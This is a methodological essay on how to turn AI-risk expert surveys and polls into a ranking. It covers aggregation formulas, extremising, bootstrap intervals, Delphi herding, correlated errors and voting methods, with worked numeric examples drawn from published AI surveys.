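The figures are much higher when people can express concern about AI without having to choose it over other issues. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that 72.4% agreed in 2023 that AI safety was "one of the most important issues in the world today", which a person could also say of any number of other issues.

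These answers are compatible, because a voter can believe that AI threatens humanity and still consider this month's rent more urgent. However, the polls don't isolate the effect of format, because they asked about different things and compared AI with other political issues, not AI risks with one another.

A pick-one question also reveals little about the people who don't pick AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats call AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If only 2% of voters pick AI, a sample of 1,000 includes about 20 of them, far too few to measure a difference like that. A pick-one question can also miss early changes in opinion. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in January, but found that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous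 year.

### Using both questions

A group with a few extra minutes should have the same people both rate the risks and pick their top few, using the same time horizon and the same definition of "serious". Any disagreement between the two results then comes from the form of the questions. Organisers could also ask for five picks and have each person mark the top three. If a risk does much better with five picks than with three, it may be another X, and organisers can check its ratings to see whether most of the panel considers it grave.

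When ratings would take too long, a reference risk can give some sense of scale. For instance, organisers could add a flu epidemic that kills 50,000 people to a list of pairwise comparisons. If most experts consider an AI risk worse than the epidemic, the group will know that those experts don't see the risk as trivial, but not how much worse than the epidemic they think it is.

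## Combining individual ratings into one ranking

Once the experts have answered, the organisers have a column of numbers for every risk and need a single number to sort by. Suppose ten experts each estimate the chance that two risks will cause a catastrophe within five years. For risk A, nine of them say 1% and one says 50%. For risk B, all ten say 4%. Four common formulas give these results:

| Formula | Risk A | Risk B | Ranked first |
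|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.9% | 4% | A |
| Median | 1% | 4% | B |
| Trimmed mean | 1% | 4% | B |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 4% | B |

A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Here it drops one answer from each end, which removes the 50% answer.

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the organisers first convert each probability to odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 1% becomes 1/99, and 50% becomes 1. They then multiply the ten odds together, take the tenth root, and convert the result back into a probability. For risk A, nine odds of 1/99 and one of 1 give a result of about 0.016, which is a probability of 1.6%.

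### The case for each formula

The mean makes sense if the group thinks one of the ten experts is right but has no idea which. There is then a 90% chance that the true figure is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, so the mean is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. The mean also suits a group that cares about expected harm, because averaging the experts' probabilities ranks the risks in the same order as averaging their expected deaths when everyone assumes the same death toll.

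The drawback is that one person can decide the result. Risk A comes first whenever the tenth expert answers more than 31%. If that expert typed 50 but meant 5, the correct mean for A is 1.4%, and A ranks first only because of the typo.

The median protects against this, because nobody can push a risk up the list by exaggerating an answer that is already high. But A's median would also stay at 1% if four of the ten experts said 90%, and few people would want to ignore those four experts.

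The median probabilities for a full set of outcomes also don't have to add up to 100%. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the mean probabilities that researchers gave to the five outcomes of advanced AI add up to 100%, but the medians (10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%) add up to 75%. A group that wants to calculate expected harm across several levels of severity therefore can't simply use the median probability for each level.

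A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It leaves out a single extreme answer, which may be a mistake, but it changes if more people agree with that answer. If a second expert also said 50% for risk A, the trimmed mean would rise from 1% to 7.1%, while the median would not change. The organisers should decide how much to trim before they see the answers.

The geometric mean of odds suits groups that take very small probabilities seriously. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The tenfold drop in the lower forecast reduces the ordinary mean only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but it reduces the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%.

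The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the organisers combine the experts' answers before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose a report doubles every expert's odds for risk A. The geometric mean of those odds doubles too. With the ordinary mean, the order matters. The result is 8.4% if the experts update first, but 11.1% if the organisers average first and then double the odds.

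The trouble comes with answers of 0%. A single zero makes the whole product zero, however worried everyone else is. The organisers can replace zeros with a small number, but they then have to choose the number. If one of the ten experts changes from 4% to 0% for risk B, the result depends on the replacement:

| Number used in place of 0% | Geometric mean of odds for risk B |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% |
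| 1 in 10,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 in a million | 1.4% |

With the last of these, B falls below A's 1.6%. Adamczewski could not use the plain formula on the AI Impacts forecasts because they contained so many answers of 0% and 100%, and rejected replacing those answers for headline results because the choice of replacement is so subjective. Adamczewski recommends the geometric mean of odds only if extreme forecasts deserve to be taken at face value. Someone who writes "one in a million" may have calculated that probability or may just mean "no".

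### Making the combined forecast more extreme

All four formulas give a figure within the range of the experts' answers, but the right figure sometimes lies outside it. Suppose three experts start with even odds, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that favours "yes" by 3 to 1. Each says 75%, so every formula gives 75%. Someone who knew all three pieces of evidence would multiply the three ratios, get odds of 27 to 1, and say about 96%.

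Extremising means pushing a combined forecast further from the middle to correct for this. The psychologist Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for it in 2014. One is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. The other is that errors near the ends of the scale tend to pull the average towards the middle, since someone who should say 98% has much more room to go too low than too high. In the same year, the statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed a formula:

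extremised odds = (geometric mean of odds)^a

With a = 1, the odds stay the same. With a = 3, the analysts' odds of 3 to 1 become 27 to 1, which is correct if their evidence is entirely separate. If all three had read the same report, a should be 1, because 75% would already be right. Satopää and colleagues estimated a from forecasts whose outcomes were known, but nobody can do this for AI catastrophes.

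The condition that people hold different information is hard for AI experts to meet because they read many of the same papers. It is even harder after a Delphi exercise in which they have read one another's reasons.

Rare disasters pose another problem because the formula pushes forecasts away from 50%. With a = 2, ten answers of 4% become 0.17%. That is reasonable if the experts started at 50% and their evidence brought them down. But suppose they started from a base rate of 0.1%, and each found separate evidence that raised the chance to 4%. If two such experts pooled their evidence, they should conclude that the chance is about 63%, but the formula would push their forecast below 4%.

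If the organisers use the same a for every risk, extremising can't change the order of the probabilities. It can still change the order by expected harm, because it widens the gaps between probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe from risk A would kill 4 million people and one from B would kill 1 million:

| | Expected deaths from A | Expected deaths from B |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | About 63,000 | 40,000 |
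| The same, extremised with a = 2 | About 1,000 | About 1,700 |

Extremising makes sense for questions where forecasters have separate sources and a track record. In a ranking of AI catastrophes, neither the value of a nor the starting point is known, so extremising seems more likely to add an arbitrary choice than to remove an error.

### How much the formula matters in AI surveys

Real surveys on AI show gaps much like the one for risk A. These are the answers to AI Impacts' three questions about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power:

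| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are roughly two to three times the medians. In the first row, at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Reporting only the median would hide this disagreement, and reporting only the mean, about one in six, would overstate the typical researcher's estimate.

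Whether a group's concern appears to have fallen can depend on the formula used to combine its ratings. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers. The mean chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell by more than a third, from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. The share who put it at 10% or more also fell, from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, although researchers from the added conferences held similar views to the others.

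Surveys that use words instead of probabilities also need a formula, and a common one is to count the people who answer above a cut-off. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. When everyone who answered "substantial" or "extreme" is counted, dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses ranks above worsening inequality, by 73% to 71%. In Grace and colleagues' chart, which orders the scenarios from most to least extreme concern, inequality ranks above dangerous groups.

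The spread was far wider in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where forecasters could give tiny probabilities. Seven experts and superforecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at exactly 0. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ran from below one in a million to 37%. The seven zeros make the geometric mean of odds zero unless someone replaces them. The arithmetic mean is instead sensitive to very high answers. If one of the 88 superforecasters had moved from 0% to 100%, the group's mean would have risen by 1.1 percentage points, about three times its median of 0.38%.

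Adamczewski measured how differently the formulas treat extreme answers in AI Impacts' forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work. The ordinary mean gave roughly the same curve as a geometric mean of odds that counted every probability below 10% as 10% and every one above 90% as 90%. The mean therefore loses a lot of information, especially since the survey asked some people for the years at which they would be 10% and 90% confident. Adamczewski still chose the median, mostly for convenience, and had very low confidence that it was better than the mean. The right formula depends on why people gave extreme answers, which can't be determined from the answers alone.

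### Multiplying criteria and adding up risks

Groups that set priorities often score each item on two criteria and multiply the scores. *Expert Survey* (2025) did this for research on making AI reliable and secure. It ranked research areas by "promise", which it defined as importance multiplied by tractability. Tractability meant roughly how much progress a given amount of money would buy. The definitions assumed $10 million of funding per area.

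With more than one expert, somebody has to decide whether to multiply or average first. Suppose two experts score two research areas from 0 to 1:

| | Expert 1: importance, tractability | Expert 2: importance, tractability | Multiply, then average | Average, then multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area C | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Area D | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

D ranks first if the organisers multiply each expert's scores before averaging, but C ranks first if they average each criterion before multiplying, even though neither expert thinks C is both important and tractable. The two results for C differ by 0.16, which is the covariance of its importance and tractability scores with the sign reversed. Covariance measures whether two scores rise and fall together, and here it is negative because the expert who gave C the higher score for importance gave it the lower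 one for tractability.

Which order is better depends on why the experts disagree. They may have pictured different projects, one important but nearly impossible and the other easy but minor. In that case, no project in area C is promising, and 0.09 is the fairer score. But if the true values are both about 0.5 and the experts made errors in opposite directions, averaging first cancels the errors, and 0.25 is closer to the truth. Organisers can find out which happened by asking the experts what they had in mind.

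For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), 14 workshop participants scored possible priorities for AI security, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. Because different people made the two judgements, multiplying each person's two scores was not an option. This arrangement lets people judge what they know best, but it can't show whether those who consider an area important also consider it hopeless.

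A product of 0.09 could come from 0.9 × 0.1 or 0.3 × 0.3, and a funder might reasonably treat these very differently. Both projects kept some of the information that multiplication hides. *AI Security Priorities* gives one top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness. *Expert Survey* separately highlights areas with high importance and low tractability, which may suit funders with a lot of money or patience.

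The MIT and Queensland study largely avoided the problem, because each expert spread 100 points over the severity levels. Averaging the points and then calculating mean severity gives the same result as calculating each expert's mean severity and then averaging. With medians, the order could change the result.

The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be calculated from the probabilities of individual risks alone, because it also depends on how the risks are correlated. If the study's 18 risks at or above the 10% mark were independent, and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation, because catastrophes are probably correlated and they didn't ask about the combined chance. If respondents were mostly thinking of the same few disasters when they rated different risks,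 the combined chance could be little higher than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. A group that needs the combined figure should ask respondents for it directly.

### How firm is the order?

Even with an agreed formula, a slightly different panel might have produced a different ranking. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each of the five risks with the highest mean severity:

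| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

All five intervals overlap, but some of the risks may still differ, because the uncertainty of the difference between two risks is smaller than their separate intervals suggest. If the panels' errors were independent, the interval for dangerous capabilities' 8.7-point lead over false information would run from about 2 to 15, so that lead is probably more than chance. The interval for its 3.5-point lead over power centralisation would run from about −4 to 11, so the order of those two could easily be reversed.

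Saeri and colleagues calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, which imitates running the study again with similar people. In our example, a computer would draw ten names at random from the ten experts who rated A and B, putting each name back before the next draw, so some experts could appear more than once and others not at all. It would recalculate the result for this new panel, then repeat both steps thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

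The same method works for ranks. The computer ranks the risks for every redrawn panel and counts how often each risk comes first, second and so on. For A and B, the answers are simple enough to work out exactly:

| Formula | Share of redrawn panels that rank A first |
|---|---|
| Mean | 65% |
| Trimmed mean | 26% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% |
| Median | 0.2% |

Under the mean, A leads only because one expert said 50%. That expert is missing from 35% of the redrawn panels (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and B comes first in all of those. Under the median, B almost certainly stays first when the panel is redrawn. A bootstrap shows only how much the order depends on who happened to take part, so this stability doesn't make the median the better formula. If the lone expert is right about risk A, the median puts the wrong risk first in almost every redrawn panel.

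When the panels that rate different risks share members, people should be resampled with all their answers, rather than the answers for each risk being resampled separately. Someone who gives one risk a high rating may well give others high ratings too. Including or leaving out that person then moves the scores of several risks together, so the order of those risks changes less than their separate intervals suggest.

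Readers can mistake a narrow confidence interval for agreement. Grace and colleagues point out that their interval for the date of human-level AI was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the survey was larger, not because researchers agreed more. Adamczewski shows the range of individual answers instead. The median forecast gave a 20% chance that machines could do all human work by 2048, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. A range covering 95% of the answers would have filled almost the whole chart.

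Small panels often disagree widely, and their medians also have wide intervals. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3%, and Grace and colleagues quote a bootstrap interval from 0.49% to 10%. A ranking might place AI just above another danger because of that 3%, but the interval is consistent with a risk about one-sixth as high or three times as high.

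### Publishing and rechecking the ranking

A group can avoid most of these problems by publishing its rankings under the mean, the median and a trimmed mean, with the range of ranks for each risk. A risk that ranks between first and third under all three is a safe choice to prioritise. If a risk moves from second to fifteenth, the group needs to look more closely at the individual answers and perhaps talk to the people who gave the highest ratings. Where the ranges overlap heavily, a group of leading risks is more honest than a numbered list.

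One good objection to publishing several results is that people will quote whichever they prefer. AI Impacts published a survey with separate dates for machines doing all tasks and all occupations, the second 69 years after the first. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the survey. Six gave only the earlier date, one gave both, and the rest gave neither. Adamczewski therefore prefers a single headline figure that combines the two. A group ranking AI risks could choose its main formula before the survey opens, use that formula's ranking as the headline, and put the other rankings directly beside it.

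The MIT and Queensland data on 24 risks are public, and the most useful test would be to recalculate the chances of catastrophe with medians and trimmed means. If the answers are as skewed as those in the AI Impacts survey, even dangerous capabilities would have a median of only about 7–11%, and most of the 18 risks with means at or above 10% would have medians below it. If the medians are close to the means, the study's main finding doesn't depend on a few very worried people.

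A reanalysis could also compare risks using only people who rated both. With 163 raters for lack of transparency and 155 for governance failure, at least 46 of the 272 experts must have rated both. If most of these shared raters gave governance failure the higher chance of catastrophe, its higher rank would not be due only to a more pessimistic panel. Repeating this for every pair with enough shared raters would give a ranking to compare with the published one. Large differences would suggest that the choice of panels had affected the order.

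## Showing experts each other's answers: Delphi rounds and herding

Before averaging experts' answers, a group can show the experts what the others said and invite them to revise. The best-known way to do this is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed early in the Cold War. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the method's purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

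In their experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. Over five questionnaires, the answers narrowed from between 50 and 5,000 to between 167 and 360. Nobody could check the answer, so the experiment could not show whether the estimates had become more accurate.

### How the rounds work

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of Delphi. Experts answer anonymously, which lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one and lets anyone change their mind without losing face. The organisers run several rounds and control what the experts see between rounds, usually a statistical summary of the previous one. The group's answer is a statistic, such as the median, so nobody has to endorse a common statement.

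Organisers also have to decide how to handle unusual answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which people whose answers fall outside the middle half of the group must defend or reconsider them. This can bring out an argument that the majority has missed. But it gives extra work only to people who disagree, and they can most easily avoid it by moving towards the middle.

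People whose answers are far from the group's are more likely to change them. In a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's collection *The Delphi Method* (1975), Norman Mulgrave and Alex Ducanis described a study of the most and least dogmatic students in a class. In the second round, more than half of the students outside the middle range changed their answers, compared with fewer than a third of those inside it.

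Anonymity is also easy to lose. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggests using Delphi to judge AI companies' safety policies, and holding a workshop after the anonymous survey. It warns that participants may follow "leading" experts instead of the strongest arguments. A workshop makes this more likely because everyone can see who is speaking.

### Learning and herding

Answers in a Delphi study usually converge, mainly because of learning and herding. Experts learn when they discover a new fact, hear a better argument or realise that they misread the question. Herding means moving towards other people's answers simply because others gave them. The group's figure can also act as an anchor.

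Herding can be sensible for an individual. Someone who knows little about bioweapons will probably give a more accurate answer by copying the average of people who know more. But the copied answer gives the group no new evidence, even though it looks like another expert agreeing.

The danger of herding is greatest when people answer one after another. Suppose experts take turns to say which of two risks, A or B, is worse, and each has private evidence that points to the right one two-thirds of the time. The first two experts have evidence for A, and both say A. The third has evidence for B but can infer that the first two had evidence for A. A is still more likely to be right, so the third says A as well. Every later expert is in the same position and says A regardless of their own evidence.

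Economists call this an information cascade. The first two experts have a one in nine chance of both being misled, in which case everyone on a panel of a hundred would give the wrong answer. If they had answered separately, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

In the first round of a Delphi study, experts answer before seeing one another's ratings. This prevents cascades in that round, unless the experts have already read one another's published forecasts. Later rounds lack this protection.

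### Telling learning from herding

In another chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book, M. Scheibe, M. Skutsch and J. Schofer describe a test for herding. Twenty-one people in a transport planning class rated nine goals for a new transport link on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the researchers showed them false ratings for one goal, keeping costs down, with an average very different from the real one. The researchers gave no reasons for these ratings, so the participants had no arguments to learn from.

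In the second round, several people moved their ratings towards the false average. By the third, the ratings had mostly returned to where they started, though they stayed slightly lower from then on. Numbers alone can therefore shift people's ratings, at least for a while. But the study tested only one goal in one class and had no comparison group that saw the true ratings, so it can't show how much of the convergence in a typical Delphi study is herding.

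The researchers also found that people who ended up at the most common rating tended to be less satisfied with the process and to report learning less from the feedback. They suspected that some participants had given in "only on paper". The rounds went so quickly that few people wrote down their reasons, so the feedback was mostly histograms. The researchers warned that such feedback could force an irrational and perhaps temporary consensus. This matters for a risk panel because members who privately disagree with its priorities may not act on them.

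To run a similar test without deceiving panellists, organisers can split the panel at random and show each half only its own answers. If both halves move towards the same figure, they may be responding to the same evidence. If each half settles around its own first-round average, herding is the more likely explanation. The test works only if those first-round averages are far enough apart, which a random split won't always produce.

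Another option is to vary the kind of feedback. In a real Delphi study, Meijering and Tobi (2016) gave some experts both statistics and reasons and others only reasons, then compared how much their opinions changed. Experts who see only reasons can't copy the average, although they may guess which view has more support. If experts who also see the statistics converge more, that is a sign of herding. Adding a few questions with known answers would show whether the extra convergence also made them more accurate.

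### Whether the answers improve

Early experiments favoured Delphi over meetings. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports a series of experiments at RAND in which 14 groups gave about 13,000 answers to factual questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experimental evidence in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. These results favour Delphi, but many of the experiments used students and simplified feedback, so the findings may not apply to specialists who exchange detailed reasons.

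Later experiments were less encouraging. In 2011 Fergus Bolger and colleagues found that a Delphi-like exchange brought forecasters closer together without making them more accurate. That year Jan Lorenz and colleagues paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate answers to factual questions about topics such as crime and population density, asking each question five times. Between rounds, some students saw nothing, some saw their group's average and some saw everyone's answers. Seeing other people's answers reduced the spread of opinion and made the students more confident, but it did not reliably improve the group's estimate.

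Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more hopeful result in 2017, with 1,360 people in online groups of 40. When each person saw the average answer of four others, the average of the whole group became more accurate. The people who started closest to the truth tended to change their answers least, so the others moved towards them. In other groups, everyone saw the answer of the same central person, and the group average improved only if that person's answer pulled it towards the truth.

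Feedback therefore seems to help when the people who know most are also the least likely to change their answers. That is plausible for factual questions, where people often have some idea of how much they know. It is much less certain for AI catastrophes, because nobody has a record of forecasting them and stubbornness may have more to do with temperament than with knowledge. Specialists and superforecasters were still far apart on AI after months of argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but this doesn't show which group was right to keep its view.

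### Which figure the experts see

Herding can also change the group's answer even when nobody learns anything, and the direction of the change depends on the feedback the experts see. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 40%. The organisers show them a single figure, and each expert moves halfway towards it.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 10% | 3% |
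| Second round, after seeing the mean | 10% | 6.5% |
| Second round, after seeing the median | 6.5% | 3% |

If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the upward and downward moves cancel and the mean stays the same, but the median more than doubles. If everyone moves halfway to the median, the mean falls by about a third. A group that uses 10% as its danger threshold would then drop this risk from the list because it showed experts the median instead of the mean.

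The result also depends on which experts change their answers. If the expert who said 40% moves halfway to the mean and the others keep their answers, the mean falls from 10% to 7%. That brings it closer to the truth if the true chance is 3%, but further away if the true chance is 40%.

Showing a histogram of all the answers avoids favouring either figure. People may still be drawn to its tallest bar, but they can also see when one colleague is far more worried than the rest, and ask why.

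### The cost of shared errors

Averaging many answers works because independent errors partly cancel out. Errors that everybody shares do not. Suppose each of n experts makes errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The variance of their average, which is its typical squared error, is:

variance of the average = variance of one expert × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

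When r is 0, the variance is simply divided by n. Comparing the two cases gives the number of independent experts who would be as accurate as the real panel:

effective panel size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For a hundred experts with a correlation of 0.3, the effective size is 100 / 30.7, or about three. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here. The table applies the formula to the smallest and largest panels in the MIT and Queensland study.

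| Correlation between errors | Effective size of a panel of 34 | Effective size of a panel of 163 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 163 |
| 0.01 | 26 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the larger panel is barely better than the smaller one. Nobody knows the real correlation, since measuring it would require knowing the true chances of catastrophe. A bootstrap can't reveal it either, because every redrawn panel would contain the same shared error.

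Anonymity does little about this. As Norman Dalkey notes in his chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book, people who never speak to one another can still give related estimates if, for example, they read the same book the day before. Feedback can then make their estimates more closely related.

Recruiting people who rely on different sources helps more. Ten experts from one school of thought, whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, are equivalent to about 2.7 independent experts. Five experts from each of two schools are equivalent to about 4.5 if their errors have the same correlation within each school but are unrelated between schools.

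The same arithmetic limits panels of language models. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Errors in forecasts may behave differently from errors in test answers, but a hundred models that agree about an AI risk should not count as a hundred independent opinions. Models may be more useful for suggesting arguments that the human panel has overlooked.

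### What the MIT and Queensland experts saw

Between rounds, Saeri and colleagues showed their experts histograms of the ratings, other experts' anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments. This feedback was much more informative than an average alone and gave the experts a chance to learn.

Everyone who rated a risk could read the same summary, which puts the summary in a similar position to the central person in Becker's experiment. If it exaggerates one side of the argument, it misleads the whole panel in the same direction. The example that Saeri and colleagues publish, on AI misalignment, begins with experts who expected substantial to severe harm and ends with those who doubted that AI systems have goals of their own. It appears above a list of 12 comments, although 125 experts had claimed expertise in misalignment. Experts who comment may well hold stronger views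 than those who don't.

Comments can also spread a particular reading of the question. In the published comments on false information, cyberattacks and fraud, $20 billion of damage a year counts as catastrophic, presumably because it adds up to $100 billion over five years. This is a reasonable reading of the severity rubric, and an expert who had been picturing a single huge disaster might adopt it and move many points to "catastrophic". Although that would be learning rather than herding, it could still distort the ranking by raising risks with steady financial losses more than risks such as misalignment.

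To save experts time, the survey form also came pre-filled with their own earlier answers. Keeping an answer therefore took no effort, which probably discouraged both herding and learning. Pre-filling also makes the results harder to interpret, because an unchanged answer looks the same whether the expert considered the feedback or never looked at it.

Saeri and colleagues don't report how much the ratings changed between rounds, so we can't tell from their paper whether the feedback changed the order of the risks. The best test would be to compare the first-round and third-round rankings using only the 214 people who completed all three rounds.

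The written comments show that experts reacted in different ways. One, who considered every type of organisation at least highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating." Another raised several vulnerability ratings for overreliance on AI even though the other experts' ratings were low, which is the opposite of herding. A third seems to have learned from the other experts, saying their input had clarified that the companies deploying AI systems control how misinformation spreads, and rated those companies as primarily responsible. The researchers selected these comments for publication, so we can't tell from them how common each reaction was.

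### Choosing what counts as consensus

Many Delphi studies end by listing what the experts agreed on, and the list depends on the definition of agreement. Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus test to the five-point ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They didn't apply one to the severity ratings, because the experts had spread points over several levels.

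The paper states its test for consensus in three ways. In the main text, at least 90% of answers must be within one point of the median, and more than 60% must be exactly on it. In the supplement, the second figure is more than 50%. Some figure captions mention only the 90% requirement. Suppose everyone answers 2, 3 or 4, and the median is 3. If 45% answer 3, the panel meets only the captions' version of the test. At 55% it also meets the supplement's, and above 60% it meets all three.

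The researchers found consensus in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" (5, the top of the scale), but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable" (3, the middle). They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. This may be true, but the scale also helps to produce the pattern. When the median is 5, at least half of the experts must have answered 5, because no higher answer exists. A median of 3 can occur with far fewer experts answering 3.

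For example, suppose experts' underlying opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Each expert answers with the nearest whole number, or with 5 if their opinion is above 5.

| Centre of opinion | Answers on the median | Answers within one point | Consensus by the main text's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 94% | No |
| 5 | 73% | 97% | Yes |

The experts disagree equally in both rows, but those at the top of the scale can't record half of their disagreement. An effect like this could explain much of the gap between 14% and 81% if the researchers required a majority on the median. If they used only the 90% requirement, both rows would pass, and the gap would be better evidence of real differences in agreement.

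A middling score can also hide disagreement. In a Delphi study of American drug policy, which Irene Anne Jillson describes in Linstone and Turoff's book, 21 goals received an overall score of "may or may not be feasible". That was the most common answer for only eight of them, and the votes on another 11 were polarised or widely scattered. Readers who saw only the overall scores might have thought the panel was unsure about these goals, when many of its members had firm and opposite views.

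Some organisers therefore look for disagreement on purpose, using a method called a policy Delphi. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes one with 29 European AI experts, whose first round was designed to find the issues that divided them most. The study sorted the results into high, medium and low consensus. These three levels are more informative than a single consensus threshold, although publishing the full distribution of answers is better still.

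How to interpret agreement also depends on what the experts disagreed about. Saeri and colleagues regard disputes over who is vulnerable as largely factual, and disputes over who is responsible as largely about values. More evidence could in principle settle the factual disputes, but agreement about responsibility after another round may be a compromise rather than a gain in accuracy.

### When to stop

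Aiming for consensus gives organisers a reason to keep going until the dissenters give in. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed stopping when the answers become stable, whether or not people agree. They compared the histograms from successive rounds and calculated the minimum number of people who must have changed their answers. For one goal, this was 6 of the 21 participants (29%) between the first two rounds and 2 (10%) between the next two.

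Ratings of a goal counted as stable if the change between rounds was below 15%, because about that share of people changed their answer even when it was already the most common one. By the third round, eight of the nine goals had met this threshold. Ratings split evenly between 1 and 5 can also be stable, so people who use the results can still see the disagreement.

The right number of rounds probably varies. *The Delphi Technique* (1986) reports a six-round study in which the groups' decisions stabilised after the fourth round. But each extra round takes time, and people drop out.

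When experts drop out between rounds, a panel can seem to converge even though nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 80 experts rate a risk at 3 and 20 rate it at 5. If 15 of those 20 leave because they feel ignored, the mean falls from 3.4 to 3.1 and the panel seems to agree more. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first and last answers of the experts who stayed, and by looking at the first answers of those who left.

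It also takes little effort to ask everyone who changes a rating to tick a reason: a new argument, a corrected misunderstanding, or disagreement from most of the group. People won't always know or admit why they changed their ratings, but their answers would help decide which round to trust. The final ranking deserves more weight if most changes follow new arguments or corrected mistakes. If most people changed their ratings because they were outnumbered, the first-round ranking is better evidence because those opinions were still relatively independent.

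## Choosing priorities by vote

If experts still disagree after the last Delphi round, the group can put its priorities to a vote. Voting methods are aggregation rules for ballots, and they can pick different winners even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 100 panellists rank three risks like this:

| Panellists | Most serious | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Loss of control | False information | Cyberattack |
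| 35 | Cyberattack | False information | Loss of control |
| 25 | False information | Cyberattack | Loss of control |

### One panel, three winners

The next table applies six methods from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* to this panel.

| Method | Rule | Loss of control | False information | Cyberattack | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each person votes for one risk | 40 | 25 | 35 | Loss of control |
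| Runoff | The top two go to a second vote | 40 | Out | 60 | Cyberattack |
| Borda | First place earns 2 points, second earns 1 | 80 | 125 | 95 | False information |
| Condorcet | The winner must beat every other risk head to head | 0 wins | 2 wins | 1 win | False information |
| Approval | Each person approves any number of risks | 40 | 100 | 60 | False information |
| Score | Each person rates every risk, and the highest mean wins | 6.4 | 3.65 | 3.35 | Loss of control |

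Loss of control wins under plurality even though 60 of the 100 panellists rank it last and it would lose a head-to-head vote against either of the other risks. False information comes last under plurality because few panellists rank it first, but it would win head-to-head votes against loss of control by 60 to 40 and cyberattack by 65 to 35.

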